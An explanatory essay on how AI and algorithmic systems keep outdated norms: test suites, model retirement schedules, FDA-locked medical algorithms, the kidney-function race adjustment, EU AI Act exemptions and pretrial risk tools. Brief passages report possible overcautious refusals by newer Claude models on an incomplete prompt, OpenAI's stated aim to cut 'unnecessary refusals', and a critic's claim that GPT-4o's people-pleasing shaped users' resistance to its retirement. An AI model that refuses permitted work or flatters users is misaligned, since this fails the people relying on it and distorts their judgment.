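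The human labels used to test a new model can also go out of date. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, counts a regression whenever the old model agreed with the human label and the new one does not. This definition is reasonable if the label is still right. On a question about norms, however, the old model and the label may agree because they come from the same period, so the new model's disagreement may not be an error.

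Suppose the first bank has 200 test questions with answers its staff approved in 2023. Of these, 180 are about facts such as fees, and 20 are about norms for addressing or advising customers. Customers' expectations have since changed on 10 of those 20. The old model gets 172 factual questions right and matches the approved answers to all 20 questions about norms. The new model gets the same 172 factual questions right plus four more, and follows current expectations on all 20 questions about norms.

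| Answers used for marking | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in 2023 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |
| Updated to current expectations | 182 of 200 (91%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |

Against the 2023 answers, the new version appears worse than the old one, with 10 regressions, all on updated norms. A bank that refuses any version with a lower score would keep the old model, even though the new one is better on both facts and norms.

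Other tests would not detect the change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running such systems safely, measures the share of requests for which two versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Both of the bank's models answer every question, so the measure would be zero. *RADE* states that it cannot detect a change in the content of an answer. It also notes that a different outcome may be an improvement, so someone has to inspect the requests that changed.

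The measured effect of switching models can depend heavily on how strictly a test marks answers. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of switches between commercial models, one switch lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking and by 0.04 points under loose marking. An answer with a new style of address could easily fail strict marking but pass loose marking.

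Refusals are harder to judge. In the trial of Claude versions, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested data from a prompt with missing information, while three newer models returned nothing because of security concerns. A test based on the older behaviour would count all three as failures, but the comparison alone can't show whether the newer models were wrong to refuse or applied a better standard of caution.

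A business could keep questions about norms in a separate set, record when people approved each answer, and ask current customers or staff to review the answers before comparing models. *RADE* recommends using a fresh set of cases alongside the permanent one, which would help if people also wrote new answers for the fresh cases. All this costs more than rerunning an old test.

This argument is based on how the tests work, and there is no good evidence of how often they have led a company to reject a model with more current norms. The effect is probably small in open-source software, because few projects appear to test at all when they switch models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) found that only 4.5% of the code changes in its sample mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

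### How old are the models in use?

The best available figures on business use come from Datadog, which has an interest in the subject because it sells software for monitoring computer systems, including those that call language models. Its *State of AI Engineering* analyses data from more than a thousand customers. GPT-4o was the most common model in the requests from March 2026, almost two years after its first snapshot. About 22% of the organisations used it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% in its first month.

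GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so any norm it learned in pretraining was at least two years and five months old in March 2026. The age of a model in use doesn't show whether its answers have become unsuitable for anyone.

Datadog concludes that companies are quick to try new models and slow to give up old ones. More than 70% of the organisations used three or more models, so many had presumably added newer models for new work and left existing systems alone. Datadog benefits if businesses believe that using several models is hard to manage, and it says its customers are an imperfect sample because they use cloud services more than most businesses do. The published figures also don't separate pinned snapshots from aliases, or show why customers kept older models.

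Some of the delay may be inertia. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) is a year-long study of publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machines. From October 2025, a version of the program released in 2024 was the second or third most common each month. This reflects the age of the server software, not of the models, and many of the servers may not belong to businesses. Switching between hosted models can also take work. In 94% of the applications that Kim saw changing models, developers had written the model's name directly into the source code, so someone had to edit the code to switch.

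## Do retirement dates stop hosted models from ageing?

A business that pins a hosted model can use it only until the provider retires it. The provider first announces a retirement date, a step called deprecation, and shuts the model off on that date. Customers have no copy of the weights, so they cannot keep running the model themselves. Retirement therefore limits how old a hosted model's norms can become while people are still using it. The limit depends on the provider's terms and on whether customers can get around them.

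### What providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants such as coding models. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also names a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, usually a year after release. For Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, that date was 14 May 2026, and Kim records that Anthropic retired the model on 15 June. Google also publishes earliest retirement dates for its stable Gemini models and sometimes moves them. It postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026.

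These terms protect customers from losing a model too soon but set no maximum age. endoflife.date, a community website that tracks when products lose support, still listed an OpenAI model from 2022 as active in November 2026. That model turns text into numbers for search and doesn't write answers, but the terms would also let OpenAI keep a chat model for as long.

OpenAI seems to be retiring models sooner than it used to. By the site's dates, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were each available for about three years and seven months. If OpenAI keeps to its planned dates, GPT-4o will have lasted two years and eight months when its last snapshots are retired on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5 will have lasted sixteen months when it is retired on 11 December 2026. The comparison exaggerates the trend, because any recent model that already has a retirement date must be short-lived. GPT-5.2, released in December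 2025, has no retirement date yet.

Notice can also be shorter than the terms suggest. OpenAI gave three months' notice when it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, although both are general-purpose models. Its page gives no reason for the shorter notice, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum contains a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice".

### How old was GPT-3.5 Turbo at the end?

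GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of OpenAI's longest-serving chat models. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-3.5 Turbo* lists its training cutoff as 1 September 2021. OpenAI announced on 22 April 2026 that it would shut the model down on 23 October, according to its *Deprecations* page.

The shutdown almost certainly went ahead. endoflife.date records it, and OpenAI has since removed GPT-3.5 Turbo from its list of upcoming retirements. Press reports cover other models with the same date. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI had withdrawn versions of GPT-4 and o1, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) adds o3-mini and o4-mini. The age at retirement is a subtraction:

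*23 October 2026 − 1 September 2021 = 5 years, 1 month and 22 days*

Any norm the model learned only from pretraining was at least this old on the model's last day. Eighteen months of that age had already passed when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and no retirement policy can remove them. Norms from post-training were more recent, but the last snapshot dates from January 2024, so its post-training material was at least 32 months old on that last day.

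The same subtraction gives lower ages for two later models. Anthropic's model overview lists March 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4's training data. The January 2025 date mentioned earlier is the point up to which the model's knowledge is reliable.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Retirement | Age of pretraining norms at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 5 years 1 month |
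| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | about 3 years 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | about 1 year 3 months |

If approval of some practice rose by 2 points a year, as in the earlier example of the bank's customers, the gap would reach about 10 points by GPT-3.5 Turbo's retirement and about 2.5 points by Claude Sonnet 4's. Nobody has measured the actual gaps, though the models' ages are well documented.

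### Ways around the date

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company, and each host sets its own retirement dates. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party summary of Microsoft's schedule, gives 31 March 2026 as the end of standard GPT-4o service on Azure and 1 October 2026 for other kinds of deployment. OpenAI planned to keep two GPT-4o snapshots on its own service past both dates. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Amazon and Google also set their own dates for the Claude models they host. Dates can differ even within one company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asks Google why the model has no shutdown date on its developer service but a date of 20 October 2026 on its cloud service.

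Some customers can also arrange an exception. OpenAI may offer continued access after a shutdown through dedicated capacity, which is hardware reserved for one customer. Developers have to ask its sales team, and the public terms don't limit how long the arrangement can last. Customers with large budgets are presumably the most likely to keep an old model this way.

Fine-tuned versions used to stay available after the models they came from were retired. A list of shutdown dates that a developer compiled in *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, shows OpenAI retiring the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but keeping customers' fine-tuned versions of it until 23 October 2026. Under OpenAI's current terms, fine-tuned versions are retired on the same schedule as their base models.

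A model's retirement date can also depend on the product. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but remain available to developers who call it from their own software. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, which OpenAI described as the final date for all plans. Yet a help page updated after June 2026 still lists GPT-4o among the older models that enterprise and education workspaces can switch on for a limited transition period.

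When Google's developer service withdraws a model, it keeps the old name working and sends the requests to a newer model. Google now routes requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, to Gemini 3.6 Flash. From 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash and are billed at that model's price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. On Google's cloud service, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud.

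If a provider reroutes requests from a retired model to a newer one, the fixed model name becomes something like an alias. The customer's software keeps running and the old norms disappear at once, but the business may never decide whether it wants the new ones. An error message is more disruptive, but it makes someone look at the code.

### What developers do when the date arrives

The Kim study cited earlier on model names written into source code also measures how open-source developers respond when a model is retired. Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded code changes) whose descriptions mention a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 commits. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of these concerned models or services that providers had already shut down.

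Two graduate researchers then checked a sample of 300 commits by hand. They agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. Others updated a list of available models or mentioned the name for an unrelated reason. Kim adjusted the estimates to account for these false matches.

After the adjustment, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, but a late migration doesn't necessarily mean the application broke. In the hand-checked sample, the researchers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs and 45% as planned work with no mention of a failure. Some of the programs were probably not in active use.

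Longer notice seems to help, but the evidence is weaker than the most striking comparison suggests. In that comparison, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, were late, against about 13% from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. But the Assistants API is an interface for building assistants, so leaving it means rewriting code, which Kim acknowledges may itself encourage planning. For three OpenAI language models with about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%. No model in the study had a firm retirement date a year ahead. Only the Gemini 2.0 Flash family had roughly a year's warning, but its date moved, and about half of those migrations were late.

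Customers who migrate late cannot keep using a model's old norms after it is retired, but they may have less time to examine the replacement. Kim recommends longer notice, which would give customers more time for testing but would also let them use the old norms for longer. Six months of notice can make a model six months older when it is retired.

The work of migrating varied with the type of application. A typical application that only sent prompts to a model needed 6 new lines of code, one that used tools needed 63, and one that retrieved documents needed 155. Fine-tuned applications needed 693, though Kim found only 62 such applications. Only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to a different provider.

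Customers with fine-tuned OpenAI models may also be unable to fine-tune a replacement from OpenAI. The forum developer's July 2026 list marks only certain GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models as still open to fine-tuning, and OpenAI plans to retire all of them on 14 January 2027. From 6 January, existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs. A company that trained its own rules of address into GPT-4o might therefore have to put them in a prompt or fine-tune a model from another source.

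Open-source repositories are a poor guide to how large firms handle model retirements. Kim could see only public code changes whose descriptions named the retired model. The data therefore leave out projects that nobody repaired, as well as a bank's private code, its contracts with the provider and its testing staff. Popular projects migrated no faster than obscure ones, but popularity on GitHub doesn't measure a company's resources. Large firms might do better because they keep inventories of their software, or worse because every change needs approval.

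### Are the successor's norms newer?

OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its deprecation list doesn't include the replacements' training cutoffs, but Terra's training text is almost certainly years newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Terra came out in July 2026, and GPT-4o, released more than two years earlier, already had a cutoff of October 2023.

The improvement can be much smaller. Kim cites the move from GPT-4 Turbo Preview to GPT-4o as typical. OpenAI shut the preview down on 26 March 2026, when GPT-4o's training text was already well over two years old. Developers who chose GPT-4o have to move again by January 2027. An upgrade also changes a particular norm only if the new training material is relevant to it.

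Some changes reflect the developer's decisions rather than a shift in public opinion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had added guardrails to GPT-5.2 to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kinds of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o. People still disagree about whether a chatbot should discourage such attachment. A customer who has to upgrade gets OpenAI's current answer, which its users might not choose.

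Providers publish little that would help customers anticipate such changes. eWEEK's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reported that, when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, it said it was working to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". This describes a change in manners, but a business could not tell from it which requests the model would begin to answer. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard suggests that this vagueness is common.

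The advice to migrating teams is similarly general. OpenAI suggests running representative requests through both models and comparing "outputs, latency, and cost". Batista recommends testing with real examples, including data formats, tool calls and error handling. A team that followed this advice would notice a changed norm only if one of its examples involved it. In Kim's sample, 11% of the changes added a line of testing or evaluation code and 8% altered a prompt, but Kim did not examine whether any of these changes concerned norms.

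Retiring a model is thus a fairly good way to remove old norms but a much less reliable way to get suitable new ones. Reviewing the replacement model's norms before the switch would reduce the risk, and is easier with six months' notice than with 60 days.

### Demands to keep old models

Many people want old models to stay available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after paying subscribers complained. Some said they needed more time to change how they worked, and others preferred the older model's manner. When OpenAI announced a second withdrawal in January 2026, it said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. One of those users wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Fortune estimated that the 0.1% could be about 100,000 people.

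It is hard to know how much such attachment should count. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model was so good at pleasing people that it had shaped their resistance to its retirement. This resembles the trust trap in Tomašev and colleagues' equations, where users keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them. But by that argument, any popular model would be suspect, and some users had ordinary reasons to object, such as unfinished creative work.

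Developers' objections to retirement are mostly about predictability. On OpenAI's forum, one asked the company not to retire the fine-tuned models that customers had spent "disproportionate amounts of time tweaking". In November 2026 a poster in another thread asked it to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". These customers want the old behaviour, presumably including its norms, because they built their products around it.

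Researchers have a different reason to want old models kept available. Michaelov and colleagues point out that nobody can replicate work on a hosted model after the provider withdraws it, so the research "expires" with the model. They suggest that providers let users specify an exact version and commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period. They know of no provider that does both and promises to. In October 2026, a week before GPT-3.5 Turbo's shutdown, someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs from an earlier version. Retirement also hampers the direct test of ageing norms described earlier, which needs the same model to stay available for years.

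Anthropic has gone some way towards meeting these demands. Its *Model deprecations* acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate, deprives researchers of models for comparison, and carries risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. The company has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It has not promised outside access, however, and in a later update on Claude Opus 3 it called its steps towards continued access "exploratory".

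A provider could preserve a retired model's weights and still limit the age of the norms in use, for example by letting researchers query the model but not letting businesses build customer services on it. That would allow researchers to replicate earlier work, but it wouldn't help the people who miss GPT-4o.

Customers who cannot accept any retirement date can run an open model on their own server. TecAdmin recommends this to readers whose work doesn't need the newest hosted model, because an open model "never gets retired". A developer on OpenAI's forum threatened to switch to open models after the April 2026 announcement. Kim's figure of 8% for changes of provider suggests that few developers leave, but those who switch to an open model lose the retirement date that would have ended their use of an old one.

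## Why do approved medical and other regulated algorithms stay unchanged?

The makers of regulated algorithms could update them but often don't, because an approval applies to one version and a change may require a new review. The result is a locked algorithm, as defined earlier.

The rules that keep these systems fixed are well documented. Evidence that the systems preserve old norms comes mostly from individual cases. The two described below concern a medical formula and a scoring tool for courts, not language models.

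### Approval applies to one version

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices between 1995 and June 2026, 977 of them from 2023 or later. About 96% went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

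The maker must generally apply to the FDA again before releasing a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily have such an effect. An algorithm that kept learning during use would be even harder to approve because, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out, it could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

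The argument for locking an algorithm is much like the one for pinning a hosted model. Test results stay valid, and if a device harms a patient, investigators can rerun the version that produced the result. If a locked algorithm found 92% of the tumours in a test, a retrained version might find 94% overall but miss more tumours in one type of patient, and nobody would know until someone retested it. Radiologists also learn a device's usual errors, such as mistaking old scars for tumours, and can't allow for them if they change without warning.

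The argument has a limit, because the test also covered only certain patients and scanners. A locked algorithm can become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment or starts to treat a different population. Its norms can go out of date in the same way.

Most of these devices have few norms to go out of date. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the authorisations, and marking possible fractures on an X-ray involves no etiquette or opinion. Norms enter medical algorithms less obviously, through choices such as whose results count as normal, how much risk justifies treatment, and whether a patient's race or sex should affect the answer.

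### Changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers to get some changes approved before they make them. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can carry out the changes without applying again. The current guidance on such plans for AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), appeared in August 2025. Its summary asks for the same three parts as the previous edition, in which the FDA (2024) described them in detail:

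- In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, explains the reason for it, and states how often updates will come and whether people or software will carry them out.
- In the modification protocol, the maker sets out what data it will use, how it will retrain the algorithm, what results the new version must achieve in tests, and how users will learn about the update.
- In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

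The FDA gives examples of changes that may qualify. A maker could retrain the algorithm on new data from the same kind of patients to improve its accuracy, make it compatible with another model of scanner, or get the device authorised for a particular subgroup of the original patients once the maker has enough data about them. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends that makers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

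A maker that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device, and changing the plan generally requires a new application. But the plan allows updates without requiring them, because the FDA does not count leaving the device unchanged as a departure from the plan.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. Its maker updated the locked algorithm under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for recognising its absence. The maker also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse.

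Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that about one in six public summaries of devices authorised in 2024 mentioned a plan. The real share could be somewhat higher, since a summary may leave the plan out. Makers of devices without a plan need a new application for any significant change, whether it concerns accuracy or norms.

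### The race adjustment in kidney tests

The best-documented case of an outdated norm in a medical calculation involves estimates of kidney function, and it predates most AI devices. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by how fast they filter blood. Measuring this rate directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it with an equation that uses the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. The equation has a few fixed numbers and involves no machine learning, but like a locked algorithm, it gives the same result for the same inputs until someone replaces it.

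For more than two decades, the standard equations also included race. The College of American Pathologists' *Eliminating Race from Equations for Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (2021) lists versions from 1999, 2009 and 2012 with a race adjustment. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had, on average, a higher measured filtration rate than others with the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, which is incorrect according to a news article republished by the College of American Pathologists.

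The 2009 equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate of kidney function by 1.159. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, it gave 18.5 if his doctor recorded him as white and 21.5 if his doctor recorded him as Black. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to collect waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20. The man recorded as white could start collecting time immediately, while the man recorded as Black, with the same creatinine level, had to wait until it rose to just over 3.7.

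Medical opinion turned against the race adjustment before the official equations changed. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped using it in 2017. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which consulted doctors and patients and tried to balance "social justice with scientific rigor", according to CAP Today's *Pathology, lab organizations endorse use of CKD-EPI 2021 race-free equations*. The task force recommended a new equation, published in 2021, that left race out and recalculated the other numbers. *AACC/NKF Guidance Document on Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* attributes the decision to a recognition that race does not define distinct biological categories. For the man in the example, the new equation gives 19.8 whatever his race.

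The change did not simply improve accuracy. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), who developed the new equation, compared both versions with directly measured filtration rates. The table gives the median error.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
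| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The error for Black participants stayed about the same size but changed direction, so the equation now tends to make their kidney disease look slightly worse than it is, which can lead to earlier treatment. The error grew for everyone else. Accepting this trade-off depends partly on the judgement that it is fair for two patients with the same blood test, age and sex to get the same result.

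The race adjustment was partly biased, because the muscle explanation, if wrong, was already wrong in 1999. It was also partly stale, because many doctors at that time accepted race as an ordinary medical variable, and by 2021 their professional bodies did not.

### How long the correction took

Adoption of the new equation began slowly. ARUP, a laboratory company connected with the University of Utah, describes a survey that pathologists sent to US laboratories in March 2022, six months after the equation's release. About 77% of respondents knew about the equation, more than 30% had adopted it, and another 32% intended to by the end of the year. More than half of those that had not adopted it were unsure when they would, according to Bonislawski (2022). If every laboratory had kept to its plan, a little over 60% would have been using the equation 15 months after its release. The survey does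 not show how many laboratories adopted it after March 2022.

Laboratories were slow to switch even though the new formula was public and free and no regulator had to approve the change in each laboratory. Other fixed systems might persist for similar reasons. A calculation can stay in use simply because thousands of organisations each have to change their own software, retrain their staff and explain to doctors why a patient's result has changed.

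Replacing the formula also did not help patients who had already qualified late because of it. From January 2023, the network that runs the US transplant system required hospitals to find Black patients on their waiting lists who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment, and to correct their waiting time within a year. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received a correction, which added an average of two years to their waiting time (Associated Press, 2024, *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney transplant*).

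Hospitals could do this because they often still had old creatinine results on file and could easily put them into a new equation. A chatbot that gave outdated advice for several years would rarely leave a record this usable.

### Could a change plan cover a change of norm?

The kidney equations show how the American rules might handle a real change of norm. If the 2009 equation had been a locked device with an update plan like Fibresolve's, a new version would have had to do no worse than the old one in any subgroup. The 2021 equation would probably have failed, because the error for patients who were not Black rose from 0.5 to 3.9. The maker would then have needed a new application, in which it could argue that treating patients alike, and no longer delaying care for Black patients, made the device safer overall.

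A maker has to choose the changes and pass marks in its change plan before the FDA authorises the device. In the earlier example of the bank, answers approved in 2023 made a model with more current norms look worse. A change plan can have the same effect, but unlike the bank, the maker can't revise the pass marks without returning to the regulator.

A device maker could still plan for some changes in norms. For example, it might plan to retrain a skin-disease classifier every two years on diagnoses by a newly chosen panel of doctors, and to test it against that panel's judgements. This would bring in changes in what doctors regard as worth treating, as long as the device kept its intended use. The maker would have to commit to a way of finding the new norm, but wouldn't need to predict it. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a pass mark that changes with each panel, because the agency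 prefers specific changes that the maker can verify.

The FDA allows a plan to include updates that software makes automatically, but it expects limits on their range. Such limits are probably wise for norms too, since they would help keep out the short-lived fluctuations discussed earlier.

### The European rules on modification

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some tools for hiring, credit and policing. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification".

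Under the AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under Article 43, changes to systems that keep learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them. A provider could therefore plan regular updates of a system's norms at the start, much as an American maker could.

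The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the definition of a substantial modification.

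Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains that the exemption covers a type and model, not just the individual copies already sold. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. If the design changes significantly, all the requirements apply, including the conformity assessment.

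By contrast, *Article 111, EU AI Act* requires systems intended for use by public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. This copy of the rule predates the Omnibus, whose introductory paragraphs give no new date for these systems.

The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation does not explain how large a change has to be to end the exemption. An introductory paragraph of the original Act partly clarifies this by treating a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the definition of substantial modification refers to changes planned in the first conformity assessment, which an exempt system has never had under the Act. The provider therefore seems to have no way to get an update to the system's norms approved in advance.

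### Does the exemption reward leaving systems alone?

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the EU AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that a system placed on the market before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it, according to Daily AI Bites. Agent Liability EU reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the delay and the exemption "a loophole".

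For example, a company might sell the first copy of a program that ranks job applications in November 2027. By 2030, many employers no longer think it fair to mark applicants down for years spent caring for children, and the company considers retraining the program. If the retraining counts as a significant change, the company has to meet every requirement for high-risk systems, including those on documentation, human oversight and the quality of training data. If it leaves the program unchanged, it can keep selling it without meeting any of them. The company keeps the old norm in the program because correcting it would cost more.

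Nobody can measure this effect yet, because the first deadline is in December 2027. Some evidence comes from a comparable rule in American environmental law, which required new coal-fired power stations to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing ones until their owners made major modifications. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) examined a period of stricter enforcement and found that the owners of plants likely to be affected reduced their capital spending, but found no clear effect on fuel efficiency or emissions. Software is much cheaper to change than a power station, but the result suggests that owners respond when a modification would end their exemption.

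Other pressures encourage makers to update their programs. Customers may prefer a product that meets the new rules, and laws on discrimination and product liability apply whether or not the program changes. A program built on a hosted model will also lose that model when the provider retires it, and replacing the model may well count as a significant change. The exemption is therefore likely to last longest for systems that run on the maker's or customer's own copy of a model, which no outside provider can retire.

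There is a convincing case that the exemption gives companies an incentive to avoid updates, but not yet that they will act on it. Lawmakers had a practical reason for the exemption, since the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and applying the rules to every system at once could have removed useful ones from the market. A fixed date for all existing systems, like the one for public authorities, would have given companies time to comply without tying the deadline to updates. A company that must comply by a set date anyway saves little by avoiding changes.

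### Predictions from before a reform

American courts have used fixed scoring tools for years, and these can also fall out of date. In many places, a judge deciding whether to keep a defendant in jail until trial sees a score that estimates how likely that person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Developers base these scores on the records of earlier defendants. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, draws on about 750,000 past cases and considers nine factors, such as age and previous convictions. Courts can adopt such a tool without anything like FDA authorisation, but they often keep the same version because a new one needs new data and another validation study.

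Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue in *Danger Ahead* that pretrial risk assessment tools produce "zombie predictions". Developers collected the data under older bail practices, before many courts introduced reforms that help defendants return to court. The scores can't reflect those reforms, so they may overestimate the risk of release. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, found that clearer summons forms and text-message reminders in New York City reduced missed court dates by 13–21% among people accused of minor offences.

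Suppose that 20 out of 100 defendants with a certain record missed court in the old data, and that reminders then reduce the number to 16. The tool still reports a risk of 20%. If local rules recommend release only when the risk is below 18%, the tool will advise against releasing people who now meet the court's standard. The tool's error is factual, but it arose because people's views changed about how to treat defendants.

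Old data do not necessarily exaggerate the risk that defendants will miss court. In 2017, New Jersey nearly abolished money bail and began using the Public Safety Assessment. Its judiciary reported that defendants in the 2014 group attended 92.7% of their court dates, compared with 89.4% for the 2017 group. A tool based on the earlier figures would have slightly underestimated the risk. But the two groups are not strictly comparable, because the reform also changed who was released before trial and who was jailed.

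Another reply is that the scores may have little effect on decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Judges changed their bail decisions at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their earlier habits. An outdated prediction does little harm if judges ignore it, though a tool they ignore is also of little use.

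In *Bias In, Bias Out*, an article about racial inequality in risk assessment, Mayson (2019) argues that all prediction uses the past to guess at the future, so a judge who relies on experience has the same problem as a statistical tool. The judge's experience may be just as out of date, and it is harder to inspect. But a judge who sees more defendants coming back to court can begin to revise their expectations, whereas a fixed tool will keep scoring defendants the same way until someone updates it.

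Koepke and Robinson recommend that courts that keep pretrial risk assessment tools base them on recent local data and update them continually. If a reform reduced every defendant's risk in the same proportion, the tool would still rank defendants correctly, and the court would only need to adjust the threshold. But court-date reminders probably help forgetful defendants more than those determined to flee, so the ranking may need correcting too.

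They also point to the rules that turn a score into a recommendation, such as the 18% threshold in the example. Deciding how much risk justifies keeping an unconvicted person in jail is a moral judgement, and it can become outdated even if the statistics are accurate. Changing the threshold requires no new data or retraining, but someone with the authority to change it has to notice that it exists.

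## What happens to models built into phones, cars and appliances?

Manufacturers now build small language models into phones and computers to suggest replies, summarise recordings and rewrite messages on the device's own processor. The owner usually can't replace the built-in model, and the manufacturer decides whether to send a newer one, so the model's norms stay current only while those updates continue.

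Apple, Google and Microsoft explain in some detail how their updates work. Their documents provide evidence about how models are replaced but not about norms, and they don't show that an outdated model on a device has harmed anyone.

### Hosted or local?

Some devices that seem to contain a model actually send requests to one hosted elsewhere. Suppose two carmakers launch similar voice assistants in 2027. One sends the driver's questions over the internet to a hosted model, and the other runs a small model in the car. Drivers would notice little difference at first.

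The first assistant changes whenever the provider or the carmaker switches models. Like any hosted model, it can change without notice or be retired. If the provider retires the model after the carmaker has stopped maintaining the service, the assistant may stop working. The second assistant could still be answering questions in 2040. Unless the carmaker has sent it a new model, it will answer with the norms of 2027 or earlier.

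The same distinction applies to speakers and toys. A talking toy that goes silent when the internet connection fails probably relies on a hosted model, while one that keeps talking must be running something locally.

A single device can use both a built-in model and one on a remote server. Google's *About Android AICore* describes phone features, such as suggested replies, that keep working in airplane mode because the phone does all the processing. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* describes two models that app developers can use, one on the device and a more capable one on Apple's servers. An app that sends only its harder questions to the server could therefore apply different norms to easy and hard questions.

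### How a new model reaches the device

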